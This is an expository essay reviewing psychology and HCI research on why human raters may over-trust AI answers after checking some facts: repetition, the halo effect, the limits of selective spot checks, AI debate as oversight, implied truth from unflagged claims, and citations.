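Looking up a detail repeats it, which a photograph doesn't do. The rater reads the approval year in the answer and again on the regulator's page, and repetition can itself make a statement more believable. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and later judge the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, even when those statements are false.

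*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies often report larger effects, partly because those that find nothing are less likely to be published. After correcting for this, the meta-analysis found that repeated statements were rated truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings followed a bell curve, an average repeated statement would be rated truer than about 64% of new ones. Ye and colleagues call the effect small, and it varied considerably, depending partly on the type of statement and on what participants were doing when they first saw it.

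Some of this added belief may be reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more improves accuracy when their source is usually truthful but sometimes makes mistakes. For a rater, it matters where the repetition comes from. A rater gets new evidence for an approval year from a regulator's page that gives the same year, but not from rereading the chatbot's sentence.

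Ease of processing may not be the whole explanation. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses response times to separate the stages of a judgment, and attributes the effect to a combination of easier reading, a bias toward answering "true" and a faster build-up of support for the statement.

Repetition also seems to matter less when people think about accuracy from the start. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 statements about invented products, then asked them to rate the truth of these and 60 new ones. In one experiment, 527 participants only read the first set, and they later rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. Labels identifying some statements as advertising did not significantly lower the later ratings. In the other experiment,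 519 participants rated the truth of each statement when they first saw it. Their later ratings of repeated and new statements did not differ significantly, although the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small difference.

Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement may store a tag marking it as true or false, and can sometimes recall that tag later instead of relying on familiarity. But the protection may not last. They cite earlier work by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the repetition effect returned after a week, even though participants had judged accuracy at the start.

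Raters are usually told to judge accuracy, but that instruction may not be enough to protect them. Participants in both of Bell's experiments eventually judged whether the statements were true, and the effect was absent only among those who had also judged each statement when they first read it. A rater who assesses every claim as she reaches it resembles those participants. One who reads the whole answer, looks up a few facts and then gives an overall verdict is closer to the participants who showed the effect. The truthiness experiments are a further reason for caution, because their participants were judging truth from the outset and the photographs still influenced them.

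### A familiar kernel of truth

If a rater trusts the approval year more after seeing it twice, that affects only the year. Repetition can explain carry-over only if the familiarity of one part of an answer also makes other parts more believable. McLennan (2023) comes closest to testing this in the thesis *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, which examines whether a familiar "kernel of truth" makes a whole claim more credible.

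Participants read 40 trivia claims and rated how interesting they were. They later judged whether the claims in a second set of 40 were true. Ten were exact repeats, ten were new, and twenty combined a familiar part with a new one. For example, someone who had read that the Nile River flows northwards might later see the claim that the Nile River is the longest river in Asia. The familiar part was the subject in some mixed claims, as in this example, and the rest of the sentence in others.

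In the first experiment, 292 people made these judgments after a ten-minute break. They accepted repeated claims 25 percentage points more often than new ones. They accepted partly familiar claims four or five points less often than new ones, though the difference was significant only when the familiar part was at the end of the sentence.

Participants may still have remembered the original sentences and noticed that something had changed, so McLennan ran a second experiment with 208 people and lengthened the break to almost three days. Repeated claims again had an advantage, now of 15 points, and partly familiar claims did not differ reliably from new ones.

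A third experiment, also with 208 people, tested whether partly familiar claims seem truer beside new claims than beside repeated ones, as they should if ease of processing depends on comparison. Half of the participants saw them mixed only with repeated claims, and the other half only with new ones. Both halves accepted the partly familiar claims about equally often. In the half that saw new claims, the difference between partly familiar and new claims was about one point, with a confidence interval from −5 to 7 points.

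McLennan concludes that these results fit the referential theory better than they fit fluency. According to the referential theory, a claim seems true when its ideas are coherently linked in memory. Reading a whole claim again strengthens those links. Reading about the Nile makes the river more familiar but doesn't link it to the idea of being the longest river in Asia.

This result is evidence against the idea that familiarity automatically spreads, but the study did not test verified details. Participants never learned whether the original claims were correct. Half of the initial trivia claims were true and half were false, so the familiar part could come from a false sentence, and a partly familiar claim could be true. Often the familiar part was only a phrase such as "the Nile River", which is neither true nor false. A rater who has looked up the approval year, by contrast, knows that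 a complete statement is correct.

The claims were also single sentences with no reasoning. The facts in the screening answer all concern one test and appear to lead to the conclusion. The referential theory might therefore predict an increase in belief in the screening answer's conclusion, since the answer supplies the links the Nile claim lacked. The interval in the third experiment also does not rule out an effect of a few points, and McLennan notes that partly familiar claims might have had more influence if they had made up less than half of the test.

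The effect of familiar wording also seems to depend on timing. McLennan describes experiments by Silva and colleagues in which participants read claims, such as that most accidents at work occur on Mondays, and then judged altered versions that named Fridays instead. People tested immediately rated the altered claims as less true than new ones, but people tested a week later rated them as more true. Familiar wording can evidently make a false claim seem truer when readers no longer remember the original, which is less likely when a rater finishes an answer in one sitting.

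### What ease can explain about a lookup

Fluency could plausibly explain why an answer full of concrete details might seem convincing before anyone has checked it. It is less able to explain why confirming a detail would increase trust further. Participants in the experiments on photographs and repetition learned nothing about whether the source was reliable, whereas a rater who confirms the approval year learns that the chatbot got that detail right. She may trust the conclusion more because she treats the correct detail as evidence of the chatbot's reliability, whether or not she gives it too much weight.

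An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some raters look up the four facts while others only read them twice. If familiarity caused the carry-over, both groups should accept the conclusion about equally often. If the raters who looked up the facts accepted it more often, confirming the facts would have to explain the difference. Those raters might infer that the answer is reliable, or their good impression of one quality might spread to another (the halo effect).

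Because ease is relative, simple facts could even lower a rater's trust in the reasoning that follows them. A page of probability calculations may feel unusually difficult after four short statements, and a rater who takes difficulty as a sign of error would then trust the calculations less. In that case, familiar facts would help an answer with a simple conclusion more than one with a careful explanation.

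The screening answer's wrong conclusion, 90%, matches the detection rate, so the figure is already familiar when the rater reaches it, while the correct 9% looks odd until someone explains it. A rater might therefore prefer the wrong answer because it is easier to follow, even if she looked nothing up.

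## The halo effect

A rater who has confirmed four facts in the screening answer may form a good opinion of the whole answer, and that opinion may make its reasoning seem better than it is. This would be a halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one good quality, influences judgments of separate qualities. Unlike processing fluency, a halo could improve the rating of a passage that was hard to read. A halo also differs from justified carry-over, where one quality is evidence of another.

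### Officers, lecturers and essays

Thorndike (1920) described the effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, using superiors' ratings of army officers. The official plan required superiors to rate physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character independently of one another. In one case, summarised in *Procedures in employment psychology*, a single judge rated 137 aviation cadets. His ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Thorndike thought that superiors saw a man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every rating.

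A halo could just be a guess about something unknown, as when people who like a politician assume that he has sensible views on a subject he has never discussed. A more surprising halo would change how people judge something they can see or hear for themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested this stronger possibility with 118 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a noticeable accent. He was warm and respectful towards his students in one interview and cold in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

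Students who saw the warm interview gave him an average of 5.48 out of 8 for likability, compared with 3.18 from those who saw the cold one. Most of the first group also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the second group found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the great majority of the second group did not. Since he might simply have smiled more when he was being friendly, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed. (A silent video can't rule out that his accent was milder in the warm interview.)

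The students didn't notice the influence. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether those other ratings had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview tended to say that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, although the researchers had varied only how he behaved towards students. A rater's claim that she judged an answer's reasoning on its merits is therefore weak evidence that she did.

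The appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, unlike whether a conclusion follows. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment that is closer to rating an answer. Landy and Sigall (1974) asked male students (sixty, according to Simply Psychology's *Halo Effect*) to mark an essay. The students marked it substantially higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, especially if the essay was poor. They didn't need to guess the essay's quality from a photograph, because they had the whole text in front of them.

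### Qualities that really go together

Thorndike's correlations alone can't establish a halo, because fit cadets may also have been somewhat better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson add that judges with different tastes can produce correlated ratings even if neither rating influences the other. A football player may admire hearty manners and a muscular build, while a drama student admires wit and a slender one. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men slender, each judge's ratings of personality and looks will correlate.

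Research on performance ratings at work has the same difficulty. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, call the actual correlation between two qualities "true halo" and the effect of a rater's general impression "halo error". They found no relationship between true halo and halo error, so researchers can't use the strength of the correlation between two qualities to predict halo error. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argues that researchers should stop using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research because they had so often failed to separate true from illusory halo.

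The same problem would arise for a company that asked raters to score answers separately for accuracy and reasoning. Suppose the two scores correlated at 0.6. If experts who checked everything found the same correlation, the raters' scores might simply reflect the answers. If the experts found only 0.3, a halo effect could plausibly explain the excess.

Even that comparison can mislead, because random errors in scoring weaken correlations. If the true correlation were 0.5 and random error made up 30% of the variation in the raters' scores for each quality, the measured correlation should be only about 0.35. A halo could then raise it back to 0.5, and the company would see nothing wrong. An experiment avoids this problem by varying one quality at random while holding the other constant.

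### Auditors and their clients

Auditing resembles partial checking because auditors form a view of a company and then examine particular accounts. Many begin with a strategic risk assessment of the client's whole business model. O'Donnell and Schultz (2005), in *The halo effect in business risk audits*, studied whether this assessment affects how auditors respond when an account changes in a way that doesn't fit what they know about the client's operations. For example, sales might rise in a year when the client's only factory was closed for months.

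In two experiments, experienced auditors were less likely to adjust their estimate of an account's risk in response to such a change if they had carried out a strategic assessment. They were also less likely to adjust it if their assessment was favourable rather than unfavourable. O'Donnell and Schultz concluded that the overall impression had made auditors more tolerant of inconsistencies. The effect may not be robust, however, because a later experiment with 40 experienced auditors and a different case found no strong evidence of it.

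Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright came closer than either of those experiments to giving auditors a record of confirmed claims. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, they told 63 senior auditors whether a client's earlier estimates had proved accurate and asked them to assess the value of an investment that had no market price. The value depended on a discount rate, which converts expected future income into a present value, so a lower rate makes the investment look more valuable. Management wanted to use 11% and supported this with the rates of three supposedly similar companies. The most similar company had a rate of 14.5%, and the least similar had 9%.

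About half of the auditors learned that management had valued other investments accurately in the past. The rest learned that management had been forced to reduce its earlier valuations. Both groups then saw the same kinds of evidence for the new investment:

| Average judgment | Accurate record | Inaccurate record |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny needed (5 = typical, 9 = more than typical) | 5.33 | 6.57 |
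| Reasonableness of using the least similar company (1 = not reasonable at all) | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| Discount rate chosen | 12.38% | 14.03% |

The lower discount rate meant that the first group's figures implied an average gain of about $6.7 million on the investment, compared with $3.7 million for the second group.

The difference in scrutiny is justified, since a client with a poor record needs closer checking. A good record might also justify some of the difference in discount rates, because managers who were right before are more likely to have chosen a sensible figure now. But a good record can't make a comparison company more similar to the investment, and the auditors could judge that similarity directly because they had each company's industry, products, age and size. Ten audit partners first assessed the case without any record, and all chose a rate of at least 14%. When they then learned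 how accurate the earlier estimates had been, all ten said it would not change their view of the comparison companies.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two groups rated the better comparison companies. As with the student essays, the impression seems to have mattered most where the work was weak. If the same is true of AI answers, raters would be most generous to answers with bad reasoning.

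This experiment comes closest to testing whether a confirmed detail inflates trust, but it doesn't test that directly. The auditors read about the accurate estimates but did not confirm them, and those estimates concerned other investments, not other claims in the same document. The experiment also had no group without a record, so the gap could partly reflect distrust of the inaccurate client. In a second experiment, with 62 auditors, the record concerned an estimate for obsolete stock. The auditors again chose a lower discount rate when the record was good (12.39% against 13.53%), but the difference in their ratings of the least similar company was not statistically significant.

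### Ratings of AI-written text

Raters of AI answers also let one quality affect their scores for another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to mark specific types of error in answers from several language models. Some of the answers were distractors, which a model had written for a different request. A recipe for sloe gin is off topic if the user wanted a summary of a news article, but that doesn't make the recipe less correct. The researchers told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked distractors as less factual and more self-contradictory than the other answers.

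Hosking and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers quickly decided an answer was bad and then assumed it contained errors. Some crowdworkers may instead have misunderstood the instructions and treated an irrelevant answer as a false one. The bad impression did not affect every score, since the distractors did no worse on repetition, formatting or refusal to answer. Those faults are easy to see, but factual errors and reasoning take effort to check, so scores for reasoning may also be prone to the halo effect.

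In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively. They compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks of 300 answers for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. Because assertiveness is a feature of style, this is better evidence of a halo than a correlation between two scores. The models date from 2023, but the finding is about how people read, which newer models may not change.

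Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar result when they varied the tone of an AI system's explanations. Participants reported an error in 47.0% of neutral explanations and 40.5% of confident ones. These percentages appear to include explanations with no errors, so some of the drop may reflect a general reluctance to report errors in confident text.

That study covered tone, but it mainly examined how readers respond to flawed chains of reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw an image and a short description of a situation, then an AI system's explanation and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Park and colleagues left some explanations intact and introduced one kind of flaw into each of the others. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail,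 but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the intact explanations. The screening answer's flaw is most like a missing step, because its conclusion doesn't account for how rare the disease is.

Readers were less likely to report an error in the reasoning if they agreed more with the verdict (a correlation of −0.29) or said they would trust the system with similar judgments (−0.45). When an explanation was flawed, readers who missed the flaw rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 for intact explanations. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30.

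Park and colleagues state that their findings don't show that agreement makes people careless, and the influence could run the other way. Participants answered the question about errors before the one about agreement, so some may have agreed less because they had just found a flaw. The researchers also couldn't assign agreement as they did the flaws and the tone.

The study also concerns agreement with a moral verdict, which nobody looked up and no reference page could settle. Even if agreement did reduce scrutiny, that would show a good impression spreading from a conclusion to the reasoning for it. The rater of the screening answer instead starts with confirmed facts, and the question is whether her good impression spreads from them to the rest of the answer.

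### What a halo predicts for the screening answer

If there is a halo effect, a rater who finds an answer accurate should also score its reasoning higher. A rater following Bayes' rule could also raise that score, so the increase alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. But the two explanations predict that different factors will affect the size of the increase.

Suppose researchers truthfully tell one group of raters that the chatbot copies facts equally well whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. If these raters check four facts and find them all correct, their confidence in the reasoning should not change. A second group learns that the chatbot often invents facts when its reasoning is flawed. The same four correct facts should make this group more confident in the reasoning, leaving aside what the facts themselves imply about the conclusion. A pure halo effect would raise confidence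 by about the same amount in both groups, because both found the answer equally accurate.

This comparison would also separate a halo from a bad estimate. A rater may trust an answer too much because she thinks chatbots with flawed reasoning usually get their facts wrong. Telling her the real rates should correct that mistake, but it might not remove a halo. If her trust still rose after she understood that the lookups were uninformative, a halo would be the more likely cause.

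The two explanations also predict different changes in other scores. A Bayesian rater would raise her scores only for qualities that factual accuracy helps predict. A halo effect could raise scores for unrelated qualities too, such as politeness. Politeness could also create the halo, raising the score for reasoning before the rater had checked any facts.

A rater who knows some statistics would provide a harder test. Once she has calculated that the chance of illness is 9%, she has checked the inference directly, and four correct facts give her no reason to rate it higher. If she still scored the reasoning higher than a colleague who did the same calculation without looking up the facts, that would be the stronger kind of halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson found. An untrained rater can't assess the inference, so she has to guess its quality from the rest of the answer. We can't tell from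 her score alone whether she relied on a general impression or overestimated what four correct facts prove.

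## Spot checks and what they leave out

The rater in the screening example looked up four of the answer's five claims. If she had picked four at random, there would have been an 80% chance of checking the conclusion. But she picked the four she could look up, which ruled out the conclusion.

In a spot check, a rater checks some of the claims in an answer to judge the whole. How much the check shows depends on how she picks the claims as well as how many she picks.

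### What random checks prove

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of which is wrong, and a rater checks five at random. She finds the error 5/20, or 25%, of the time. If three claims are wrong, the chance that she misses all of them is the number of ways to choose five claims from the 17 correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose five from all 20:

P(miss all three) = 6,188 / 15,504 ≈ 40%

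She finds at least one error about 60% of the time. To raise that to 95%, she would have to check 12 claims if three were wrong, and 19 if only one was. Random checks usually expose an answer with many errors, but they often miss a single error, even if it is the conclusion.

In practice the rater doesn't know how many claims are wrong and has to infer it from her checks. If 45% of the claims in a very long answer were wrong, five random checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So if she finds no errors in five checks, she can rule out error rates above 45% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For an answer with 20 claims, she still can't rule out as many as eight errors, or 40%. To lower the limit for a very long answer to 5%, she would need 59 checks with no errors.

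These limits are worst cases, not estimates. A rater who knows from experience that a chatbot gets about one claim in 20 wrong has no reason to think the rate is as high as 45%. But her confidence then comes mostly from that experience rather than from the five checks.

Random checks have the great advantage of not relying on the assumption that a source that is right about some things is probably right about others, because every claim, including each step of the reasoning, had the same chance of selection. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer has no errors and a 40% chance that it has three. If she checks five claims at random, she is certain to find no errors in the first case and has a 40% chance of finding none in the second. Finding none therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and should raise her confidence that the answer has no errors from 60% to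 79%. That increase is justified even if the chatbot is far better at some kinds of claim than at others.

### Checks chosen for ease

Now suppose that 14 of the 20 claims are facts the rater can look up, the other six are steps of reasoning, and all three errors are in the reasoning. If she checks the five easiest claims, or even all 14 facts, she will find nothing wrong. She would get this result whether or not the reasoning was flawed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 60%. If it rises to 79%, as it should after random checks, the entire 19-point increase is inflation, unless she has separate grounds for thinking that this chatbot tends to make errors of fact and reasoning in the same answers.

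Two random checks among the six reasoning steps would find an error 80% of the time, compared with 60% for five random checks across the whole answer. But all these figures assume that the rater recognises every faulty step she examines. In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers reported an error in only 39% of the explanations with a missing step. If the rater had a 39% chance of recognising each faulty step she examined, five random checks across the answer would expose an error only 27% of the time.

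Raters have an understandable reason to prefer checking facts, because a lookup usually gives a clear result, while checking an inference may leave them unsure. Choosing lookups lets them complete more checks, but the number of completed checks is then a poor measure of how well they have tested the answer.

An error in the reasoning can also do more damage. One wrong entry in a list of 20 separate facts leaves 19 correct ones. In a chain of reasoning, each step depends on the one before, so one wrong step leaves the conclusion without support. If a chain has six steps, and each is 95% reliable independently of the others, the chance that all six hold is:

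0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

Confirming three of the steps raises this only to about 86%. For the whole chain to hold 95% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.1% reliable. A reader who finds every step convincing may therefore be too confident in the conclusion, because six small doubts add up to a large one. The exact figure depends on the independence assumption. The chain would hold 95% of the time if its steps always failed together, and 70% of the time if no two ever did. (The conclusion could also be true by luck after a wrong step, so 74% is the chance that the argument holds and not the chance that its conclusion is true.)

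### Designs in which a few checks are enough

A few checks can be enough when the text or the procedure is designed for checking. An extreme example is the probabilistically checkable proof, which a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that any ordinary formal proof can be rewritten in this form. A correct proof passes every test. If the statement is false, any purported proof of it fails at least half of the possible tests, so ten independent tests would all miss the problem with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The number of symbols per test doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

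This works because the encoding spreads errors. In a simple code for a message of three digits, each 0 or 1, there is one entry for every possible selection of those digits, including the empty one. Each of the eight entries records whether its selection contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Each digit belongs to four selections, so changing one digit changes four entries. In longer messages, changing one digit also changes half of the entries. If an encoding turned one wrong claim out of 20 into ten, five random checks would find an error 98% of the time instead of 25%. A complete proof system must also test whether the entries are consistent with each other, because the checker has no correct copy to compare them with.

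In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. One AI system defends an answer, and another attacks the step that seems weakest. They continue until the dispute narrows to a single point that a human judge can check. If an answer has one error among 20 claims, checking one claim at random finds it 5% of the time, but a capable opponent can point the judge to it.

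In the screening example, the opponent would object that the 90% figure ignores healthy people who test positive. The rater would then only have to compare how many healthy people and how many ill people test positive. She could do this without statistical training, although she would have been unlikely to think of it herself. The claims the opponent doesn't dispute also become more credible, because an opponent rewarded for finding errors would probably have disputed them if they were wrong. That inference fails if the opponent can't find the flaw, and the whole procedure fails if the judge can't settle the disputed point.

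An ordinary answer has neither property. An error in one part doesn't change the rest, so the chatbot's confusion about positive results left all four facts intact. Nobody knows how to encode a paragraph of medical advice so that a bad inference would also corrupt the approval year, because the encoding requires a formal statement and mechanical rules for what counts as a valid step. An ordinary answer also has no opponent to point out its errors. Comparing two answers partly makes up for this, because if one gives 90% and the other 9%, the rater knows where to look. But neither answer explains what is wrong with the other, and if both contain the same misconception, the rater sees no disagreement.

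### Deciding whether to check

Without an encoding or an opponent, people have to decide for themselves whether to check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what 199 people did when given six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension tracked which pages they visited.

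Most participants consulted ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on this choice, but participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of visiting such a page. Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to verify depends mainly on the user, not the answer.

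The study describes this trust as something participants brought to the experiment, but measured it afterwards. Participants who had checked every answer had probably found several of them wrong, which was a good reason to report less trust. Some of the relationship may therefore exist because checking lowered trust.

Participants were also more likely to visit an ordinary web page if they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot. These doubts were a poor guide to which answers needed checking. Participants who had them rejected the chatbot's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were slightly less accurate overall.

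Visiting ordinary web pages did not measurably improve accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. It may also be because participants looked mainly for agreement between sources, and Yazan and colleagues think they were satisfied with a single page that agreed with the chatbot. Participants who used more AI tools besides the experiment's chatbot were more accurate overall. But they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the cause.

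If raters divide in the same way, the average share of answers checked can mislead the company that employs them. Even if raters check half of all answers overall, some might check everything and others nothing, so an answer's chance of being checked would depend on who received it. The experiment is only related evidence, because raters have instructions and are paid to judge. Each answer in the experiment also made a single main claim, so participants decided whether to check it, not which parts to check.

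In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues found that an answer's content affected whether people chose to verify it. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to political queries about the 2024 European elections. In a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at once to see which ones affect people's choices, they varied the topic, the truth of the content, the cited sources and the disclaimers about verification. Adding disclaimers or sources did not make participants significantly more likely to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to do so.

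The results may differ because Knor and colleagues asked about intentions, while Yazan and colleagues tracked behaviour. The materials may also explain the difference. A false answer can prompt a check only if it looks doubtful, and search results made the wrong answers in the quiz plausible. German participants may have found it easier to recognise a doubtful claim about an election in their own country.

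Both studies suggest that doubt prompts checking, since Knor and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to verify information they already doubted. Checking what seems doubtful is better than checking at random if wrong claims tend to look wrong, but worse if they tend to look right. A rater who compared the wrong 90% with the correct but surprising 9%, and had time to check only one, might well check the 9%.

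### Reading "not flagged" as "passed"

People also rely on other people's checks, and often see only the failures. A fact-checker may attach warnings to false claims but leave verified and unchecked claims unmarked. A reader who sees no warning can't tell whether the claim was checked. If she assumes it passed a check, she may believe it more than she would if no claims had warnings.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested this with news headlines. In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some saw no warnings, and others saw six of the false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. They also raised the rating of unmarked false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229 and of true ones from 0.530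 to 0.542. Both increases are tiny, but with so many participants the overall effect was statistically significant. About a fifth of the participants who were asked said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines.

The second study made the warning more visible by stamping "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, learned that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. They then said whether they would consider sharing each one. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines.

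| Headlines participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the false headlines without one. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect and reduced the share of participants who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, from 38.3% to 16.0%. This supports the explanation that people were drawing an inference from the missing stamp.

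The inference can be perfectly rational, as Pennycook and colleagues show with a Bayesian model. In a simplified version, fact-checkers never make mistakes, *h* is the reader's initial probability that a headline is true, and *c* is the probability that someone has checked it. If only false headlines get stamps, then:

P(true, given no stamp) = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*))

With *h* at 50% and *c* at 75%, as in the second study, the probability that an unstamped headline is true is 80%. This matches the study exactly, since 16 of its 20 unstamped headlines were true. Once true headlines also have stamps, a missing stamp shows only that nobody has checked the headline, and the probability goes back to 50%.

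Some implied truth is therefore justified carry-over, and inflation begins when readers overestimate *c*. If fact-checkers examined only 5% of headlines, a missing stamp should raise a reader's confidence in a headline from 50% to just 51%. In AI answers, *c* can also differ between kinds of claim. Suppose a tool checks three-quarters of an answer's dates and figures but none of its inferences. The lack of a warning should then raise a reader's confidence in a figure from 50% to 80%, but leave her confidence in an inference at 50%. If she assumes that the tool covers everything equally, her confidence in the inference will be 30 points too high.

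Pennycook and colleagues similarly worry that warnings on plainly false stories could make conspiracy theories seem more accurate, though their experiments did not test this. Such theories often connect true events in a nonsensical way to reach a false conclusion. The researchers also estimate that warnings would increase average belief in false headlines if fact-checkers marked fewer than a third of them. Based on the average effects in their first study, the threshold is closer to a quarter, and it would be even lower if readers knew how few headlines fact-checkers had checked.

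Later studies have looked for the effect in other settings. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants also saw user comments correcting four of the false posts. The comments did not significantly change belief in the two uncorrected false posts or in the true ones.

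This is weak evidence against an implied truth effect. The comments lowered belief in the corrected posts by at most 0.16 on a four-point scale, so an implied truth effect a third as large would have been hard to detect. Readers also have less reason to infer that an uncorrected post is true when corrections come from comments, because users don't check posts systematically.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images, some of which were labelled as AI-generated. When labels were in use, participants were more likely to believe false claims that appeared with human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims that appeared with labelled AI images. The first effect resembles implied truth but is harder to justify, because the labels showed only how an image was made, and a false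 claim can easily appear next to a genuine photograph. Similarly, a reader might take the absence of factual warnings in an AI answer as a sign that its reasoning is sound.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT. Human annotators had found that, on average, 43% of the individual facts in them were wrong. One group saw the plain text. Other groups saw the text with the wrong parts highlighted, the correct parts highlighted, the wrong parts removed, or the wrong parts replaced with vaguer statements that were not false.

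Highlighting the correct parts had no significant effect on trust in the AI system, which averaged 3.31 out of 5 compared with 3.22 for the plain text, or on how often participants opened the Wikipedia page provided for checking (60% against 58%). The study therefore found no evidence that marking some claims as correct increases trust in the rest, but with only about 30 people in each group, it could have missed a modest effect. It also measured trust in the system as a whole, not belief in the unmarked parts. The annotators had checked every fact, including those in unmarked passages, so readers of the version with highlighted errors would have been right to assume that everything else had passed.

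Trust rose to 3.87 when the researchers removed the wrong parts or made them vague. Some increase was reasonable because those versions were more accurate. Participants who read them also judged individual statements correctly more often than those who saw the errors highlighted. But an automatic filter would not have perfect annotations, and it might cover only facts it can look up. A filter limited to such facts would find nothing to remove from the screening answer, and a reader who knew the text had been filtered might trust the 90% even more.

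## Sources, citations and trust in AI answers

AI answers rarely come with their correct parts highlighted, but many now include citations, usually small numbered links to web pages. A citation shows where a reader could check a claim, but it doesn't mean anyone has checked it.

Readers may trust an answer more because they see a source, or because they opened the source and found that it agreed with the answer. Only the second kind of trust can involve carry-over, which starts with a confirmed claim. Most of the experiments on AI answers measured the first kind.

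### Trust in sources nobody has opened

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, and others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

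Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between no citations and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. The tests treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten. Someone who rates one answer highly will tend to rate the next highly too, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

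The answers with citations were no more likely to be accurate than the others, because the software added the links after ChatGPT had finished writing and chance determined which participants saw them. Participants couldn't have known this. Outside an experiment, a citation may be some evidence of care, but if a chatbot attaches links to good and bad answers equally often, the links are no evidence that an answer is good.

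Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the support for that claim is thin. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points to trust ratings and random citations reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving a rise of about 0.13. They did not test that rise separately across all the answers with random citations. The penalty for random citations is also puzzling, because they looked exactly like relevant ones until someone moved the mouse over them. Participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Each of those inspections would have had to lower a rating by almost three points to produce the average gap of 0.27 on its own. Yet the answers whose random citations participants inspected still averaged 7.55. Chance differences between the two groups, of 87 and 110 people, may explain part of the gap.

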